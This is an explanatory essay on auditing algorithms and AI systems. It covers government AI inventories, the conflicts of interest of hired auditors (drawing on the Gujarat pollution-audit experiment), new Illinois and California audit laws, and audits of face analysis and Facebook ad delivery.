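An audit office needs to know which systems exist before it can choose which to examine. For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems they were using or had used. Only 5% were in the public Algorithm Register. The 167 experimental systems explain some of the gap, but excluding them would raise the share to at most about 8%. The organisations said they hadn't assessed the risks of more than half of their systems.

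New York State had no inventory, and New York City relies on its agencies to report their own tools. The city's technology office points out that its March 2026 report listed a record number of algorithmic tools. That could mean better reporting or just more tools, and no one can tell which without a complete inventory. Agencies also don't know about some uses. The Forum reported in 2023 that the Department of Buildings said it used no AI, although it let inspectors use AI tools to look for defects in building façades and didn't require them to report it.

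Self-reporting also gives agencies a reason to describe their systems as harmless. The Algemene Rekenkamer found that agencies have an incentive not to classify systems as high-risk, because the strict requirements of the EU's AI Act then don't apply. New York's motor vehicles department had similarly exempted its own software. An audit office could compare an agency's inventory with records the agency has less reason to shape, such as software invoices, and ask about every product that appears only in the invoices. As with New York's hiring tools, the inventory also needs to list the systems the agency considers exempt.

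### What the contract must say

Once an auditor has found a system, the agency may have few records of how it was built and tested. The National Audit Office notes that public bodies often lack the skills to build a model themselves, so they buy one without knowing how to maintain it or check that it complies with the law. If the vendor kept the training records and test results, a statutory right to see everything the agency holds is of little use.

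As with hiring tools, the buyer has to settle this before signing. Riksrevisjonen's questions for bought systems amount to a list of what the contract should secure:

- documentation of the data sources, detailed enough to judge whether they suit the agency's own cases
- measurements of the model's quality
- logs, and control over who can access or change the system
- prompt warning of security or performance problems
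- support for as long as the agency expects to use the system

The contract should also require the vendor to answer the audit office's questions directly and to allow tests on the version in use. Otherwise a public body will again be vouching for decisions it can't check, as the passport office was.

Better contracts help only if someone can use the evidence they provide. In April 2026, twelve audit offices, including those of France, Italy, Poland and Switzerland, published a joint audit of how ready their governments were to develop AI. The National Audit Office of Lithuania's *International audit* (2026) lists a shortage of specialists as one of the main obstacles.

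### Recommendations without orders

The Dutch Court and the New York Comptroller can publish what they find and recommend changes, but they can't order an agency to switch a system off, compensate the people it harmed or rewrite a contract. After the Court audited nine algorithms, the responsible state secretary promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. When members of parliament asked the Court in 2026 how to get a better view of IT security at the justice ministry, the Court replied that it was up to parliament to question the minister about progress.

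Parliament has more power than the Court but may not get results either. The Court has published 39 reports since 2012 on problems in the Dutch criminal justice system, including long delays. The House of Representatives eventually made better information about the delays a condition of approving the justice minister's accounts for 2024, but the minister still didn't fully comply.

In New York City, a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability could act on some of the Comptroller's findings. City laws passed in 2025 require it to assess the algorithmic tools that agencies use and to create a process for complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026. In July, City Hall told City & State that the budget included six positions for it, but by late August the city had announced nothing further about its work.

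## Who should choose and pay auditors, and do their findings change anything?

An employer, unlike a government agency, can replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes, and the auditor knows this before writing the report. Under the newest American state laws, as under New York City's and the EU's, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

### What an honest report costs the auditor

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $10,000 a year from auditing an employer's screening tool, and this year the tool fails the audit. If the firm reports the failure, the employer will hire another auditor for the next four years, and the firm will lose $40,000. If it passes the tool, there is a 5% chance that a regulator finds out. The penalty for a false report would have to exceed $800,000 before the honest report became more profitable. If the chance of discovery were 20%, a penalty of just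 over $200,000 would be enough. If the employer had no say in who audits it, the honest report would cost the firm nothing, so even a small penalty would work.

The example assumes that auditors care only about money, which is unfair to many of them. But an auditor can please a client without lying. It can pick a metric that the tool passes, accept the client's definition of a legal term, or not ask about missing records.

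An auditor's reputation for accuracy can also be valuable, for instance to a vendor that has to convince sceptical customers. Credit ratings give some evidence on how these pressures balance. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

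### An experiment with polluting factories

The best evidence on hired auditors comes from a field experiment that the same researchers ran in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to have an auditor measure their pollution in three seasons each year and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The smaller of these plants hired private audit firms.

Under the rules, the board recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But a plant could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), which was less than the cost of taking the measurements.

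The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that had to use private auditors. Over two years, 240 of them went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers and the board changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Plants that hired their own auditor paid about 24,000 on average.
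- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the plants that hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants were over the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% were. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

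| | Plant hired the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "within the limit" readings in audits over backchecks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The new arrangement removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so better auditors can't explain the drop. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned that firm to the audit.

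### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants whose auditors they had assigned. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, many of which were still over the limit.

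Duflo and colleagues trace this to the board's penalties. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the board threatened the plant with closure or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Only the worst polluters were likely to face these penalties after an honest report, so they were the ones that cut their pollution.

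The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the effect on the auditors. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers think those readings were genuine. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, reports a 28% reduction for air and water pollutants combined, a figure that doesn't show how weak the result for air was.

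The experiment also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. The pollution that assigned auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This is some evidence that the bonus mattered, but something else could have caused the jump. The researchers tentatively put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300.

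Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials have any discretion, and the plant pays a fixed price.

### How much of this applies to machine learning?

The conflict of interest is the same, and Duflo and colleagues believe it exists wherever companies hire their own auditors. But they warn that their results may not hold in other industries.

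Backchecks should work well for audits that compute a number from records. Pollution changes from week to week, but a second auditor who applies the same formula to the same hiring records should get exactly the same impact ratio. If an audit firm falsifies five of the 20 audits it does in a year, a regulator who repeats four of the 20, chosen at random, has a 72% chance of picking at least one of the false ones. In New York, even a few backchecks would probably have exposed the audits based on random numbers. Backchecks wouldn't expose an employer that gave both auditors the same doctored records, so the second auditor would need to get some of the data from applicants.

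Paying auditors for agreeing with each other works less well for broad duties, such as limiting a platform's risk to elections, because two honest auditors can disagree. The payments would then reward whoever guessed the usual opinion.

Random assignment needs enough interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year, and together they offered to do more of the new audits than there were plants to audit. An auditor of a large AI developer may need months to learn how its systems work, and only a handful of organisations could do the job. Assignments could last several years, as the economists suggest for financial audits, but choosing at random wouldn't achieve much if there were only two firms to choose from.

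Penalties are the biggest difference. In the year before the experiment, the board cut off water or power to about one plant in ten. Local Law 144 has no penalty for a low impact ratio, so making auditors more honest would make New York's published ratios more accurate but wouldn't force any employer to change its tool.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it does | What it leaves unsolved |
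|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Keeps out auditors without the skills | The company can pick the most lenient accredited firm |
| Oversight board | Inspects audits, and fines or bars bad auditors | The company still chooses and pays |
| Assignment by the regulator | Ends the reward for leniency | Needs enough auditors, adequate fees and an honest regulator |
| Rotation | Reduces what one client is worth | Leniency still attracts the next client |
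| Liability | Makes a false report expensive | Auditors may decline to reach conclusions |
| Published methods | Lets outsiders find mistakes | Needs outsiders with the time and the data |

Gujarat had accreditation and rotation for years while auditors were inventing readings, so neither is likely to be enough alone. In the example above, an honest first report would cost the firm $40,000. A three-year limit would reduce that loss to $20,000, which is still a strong reason to lie.

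The usual model for an oversight board is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has supervised the auditors of American public companies since 2002. It decides who may do these audits, investigates auditors and sets fines. Congress let companies keep choosing their own auditors and didn't require them to rotate, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of rotation. Where auditors are scarce, such a board suits AI better than assigning auditors by lottery, because it needs only enough experts to check a sample of the work.

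Liability can make auditors less willing to state conclusions, and fear of it may be why some auditors of online platforms withheld theirs. A law that punishes false reports therefore also needs to limit when an auditor may decline to answer.

The remedies depend on one another. Duflo and colleagues point out that auditors would pocket a higher fee if nobody checked their work. Backchecks are weak if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring anything. A city could use all these remedies for a narrow yearly calculation such as New York's by charging each employer a fixed fee, assigning the auditor and repeating one audit in five.

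### What auditors want, and the danger of audit-washing

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini listed 438 people and 189 organisations that did algorithmic audits or closely related work, surveyed 152 of them and interviewed ten industry leaders. They recommend requiring independent audits against clear standards and publishing the main findings so that other auditors can review them. They also recommend telling people when an algorithm is making decisions about them, collecting reports of real harm, and involving the people most likely to suffer it. They are more tentative about accreditation, and suggest a formal evaluation of auditors that might lead to it.

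Auditors have a financial interest in laws that force companies to buy audits. Their support for publishing audit results is more persuasive, because publication would expose their own mistakes. Their hesitation about accreditation is also understandable, since a demanding scheme could exclude the researchers and journalists who found many of the best-known failures, while large accounting firms could easily afford to qualify.

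Without standards or disclosure, a bad audit can be worse than none. A company takes credit for an audit that never seriously tested its system, and other people stop checking the system. A German Marshall Fund paper calls this audit-washing, by analogy with greenwashing. Suppose a labour inspector has time to follow up ten of 50 complaints about hiring tools. If 20 of the employers can show a certificate, the inspector will probably start with the other 30. If the certificates came from lenient auditors, the audits have shielded some of the worst tools from inspection.

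The danger grows if a clean audit also protects a company in court. Early drafts of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a legal defence against some claims. In the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

### Illinois requires audits from 2028

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires some AI developers to undergo a yearly audit. This requirement is the law's biggest departure from the comparable laws in California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the very largest general-purpose models, so it doesn't cover an ordinary vendor of hiring tools.

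Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. From January 1, 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with these duties. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares presumably counts, but it's less clear whether earning large consulting fees from the developer does.

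The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets but could leave the auditor with little evidence to show anyone who later checks the work.

The report must describe any material failures to comply and the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. State officials can request the report, but the Act lets the developer redact their copy too.

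A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. The Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor and doesn't provide for anyone to repeat a sample of the audits. Another weakness, shared with audits of online platforms, is that the developer writes much of what the auditor checks. The law lists ten subjects the framework must cover, but a developer that sets modest limits will meet them more easily.

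### California regulates the auditors first

California's governor signed two bills about auditors on September 9, 2026. Neither requires anybody to have an audit.

From 2029, California's AB 1405, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), allows only auditors on a public state register to offer or carry out audits of the controls and processes that California law requires for AI systems. To register, an auditor must describe its services and the standards it uses, but doesn't have to pass an examination. The register must state that the state doesn't endorse any auditor. People can also report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond.

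The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors may not assess their own work or take part in an audit while looking for a job with the client. Anyone who was responsible for the system at the client within the past year can't audit it. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the client for a year after the audit. The final law dropped this, so auditors can start negotiating a job with the client as soon as the audit ends, and may already be considering one while they work on it. Reasonable pay from the client doesn't count as a conflict of interest.

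Auditors must state what they couldn't assess and keep their evidence for ten years, which would make it possible to recheck their work. But they only have to give the report to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. Licensed accountants can follow their own professional rules instead, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints about them.

SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organisations" to assess the risks of AI systems. Under the final text, given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for designation, which must cover expertise and conflicts of interest. The agency must also have a procedure for withdrawing the designation. A developer may pay for its own assessment at market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom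 Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme voluntary.

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards audit requirements and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". Legislators may propose audit bills in 2027, but compulsory audits in Illinois do not start until 2028.

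### Is it too early to require audits?

The case for waiting is that there are too few good auditors and too little agreement on what they should do. Some of the 438 people on the 2022 list did work related to auditing but no audits. A small group of firms has produced most of the published audits of hiring tools and online platforms. Illinois requires auditors to have employed or contracted with experts in the safety of the largest models, and many of those experts work for the models' developers.

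The methods are also unreliable. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that, despite much research and guidance, evaluations that measure what they are meant to remain very difficult to build. There is also little agreement about which risks matter most. A law passed now could require a poor test for years, as New York did with its median score, and create an industry that depends on it for income.

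However, firms won't train auditors until there is demand for audits, and regulators can learn even from bad audits if companies must publish them, as in New York. California's approach of setting rules for auditors before requiring audits avoids the worst of both problems, but it means companies don't have to disclose anything for several years.

The objection is much stronger for some audits than for others. An auditor can compute selection rates, and a regulator can check the arithmetic. Nobody can certify with similar confidence that a very capable model won't help someone build a weapon. Illinois partly avoids this problem by asking whether the developer followed its own procedures, which an auditor can determine, but the public may still read a clean report as proof that the model is safe.

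### Naming companies that misclassify faces

An audit can be accurate and still change nothing. The classic example of one that led to change is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It tested commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from six countries. The programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

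Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). By then, all three companies named in the first audit had released new versions. The second test also included two companies that were not in the first.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
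| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The companies named in the first audit did better than Amazon and Kairos, which it hadn't named. This suggests that publicity made a difference but doesn't prove it. Nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in the first audit, so they may have been improving too. The named companies also knew which benchmark the researchers had used and could have tuned their programs to it. Even if a program becomes more accurate, people may still not want it used on them.

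### A settlement with numerical targets

Publicity alone did not change how Facebook delivers advertisements. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues published *Discrimination through optimization*. They bought job and housing advertisements on Facebook and chose the same target audience for different jobs. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and advertisements for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female. Facebook's own system produced the difference by predicting who would respond.

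The US housing department had already filed a complaint against Facebook over housing advertisements in 2018, so this study didn't start the case. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, and settled the same day. Meta paid $115,054, the most the law allowed but a trivial amount for a company its size. More importantly, it committed to changing its ad delivery system and meeting measured targets.

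Meta's targets compare the people eligible to see a housing advertisement with those who saw it. If half of the eligible users are women but women account for 58% of views, the difference is 8 percentage points. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the difference to 10 points or less for 91.7% of covered advertisements when comparing by sex, and for 81.0% when comparing by estimated race or ethnicity. An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked the figures, and a federal court could enforce the agreement until June 2026.

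Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues tested the new system from outside in 2025. They found that it reduced the differences, but that the settlement's targets were flawed because they count views instead of people. If Meta shows an advertisement once each to 600 men and three times each to 200 women, both sexes have 600 views, but three times as many men have seen it. The new system also raised the cost of reaching each person, so a landlord with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The researchers built an alternative that reduced the differences without raising this cost.

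### European rulings that Meta didn't have to obey

Global Witness, a campaign group, ran similar tests in Europe. It bought advertisements for jobs such as mechanic and preschool teacher without asking Facebook to favour either sex. Facebook showed the mechanic advertisements mostly to men and the preschool teacher advertisements mostly to women. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that this was sex discrimination and that Meta should have monitored and corrected its system. In October 2025 France's Defender of Rights, an independent public authority, called the practice indirect discrimination and gave Meta three months to say what it would do.

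These decisions show that outsiders without access to a platform's data can produce evidence good enough for an official finding. But neither body can order Meta to change its system or set a target for it. Meta disputed the French decision. The company had already said in 2023 that it would extend its American system to job advertisements in the United States, so a technical remedy existed, but the Dutch and French bodies had no way to make Meta use it in Europe.

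### What the effective audits had in common

In Gujarat, the face analysis tests and the American housing case, an auditor the company hadn't chosen by itself measured a specific fault and later measured it again. Companies that ignored the results risked losing their electricity in Gujarat, their reputation against named competitors in the face analysis tests, and a federal court case in the housing dispute. New York's audits usually lack both an independently chosen auditor and a consequence for ignoring the findings. The European tests of Facebook had an independently chosen auditor, but Facebook faced no such consequence.

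How much pressure a company needs to fix a problem found by an audit probably depends on what the fix costs. A developer of face analysis software could collect more varied photographs and sell a better product. Facebook earns money by showing advertisements to the people most likely to respond, so fairer delivery can reduce its income. It changed its system only under a settlement.

These audits are among the best known, partly because changes followed them. Nobody has counted how many audits led to no change. A regulator could start counting them by recording every fault its auditors report and repeating the same test a year later.
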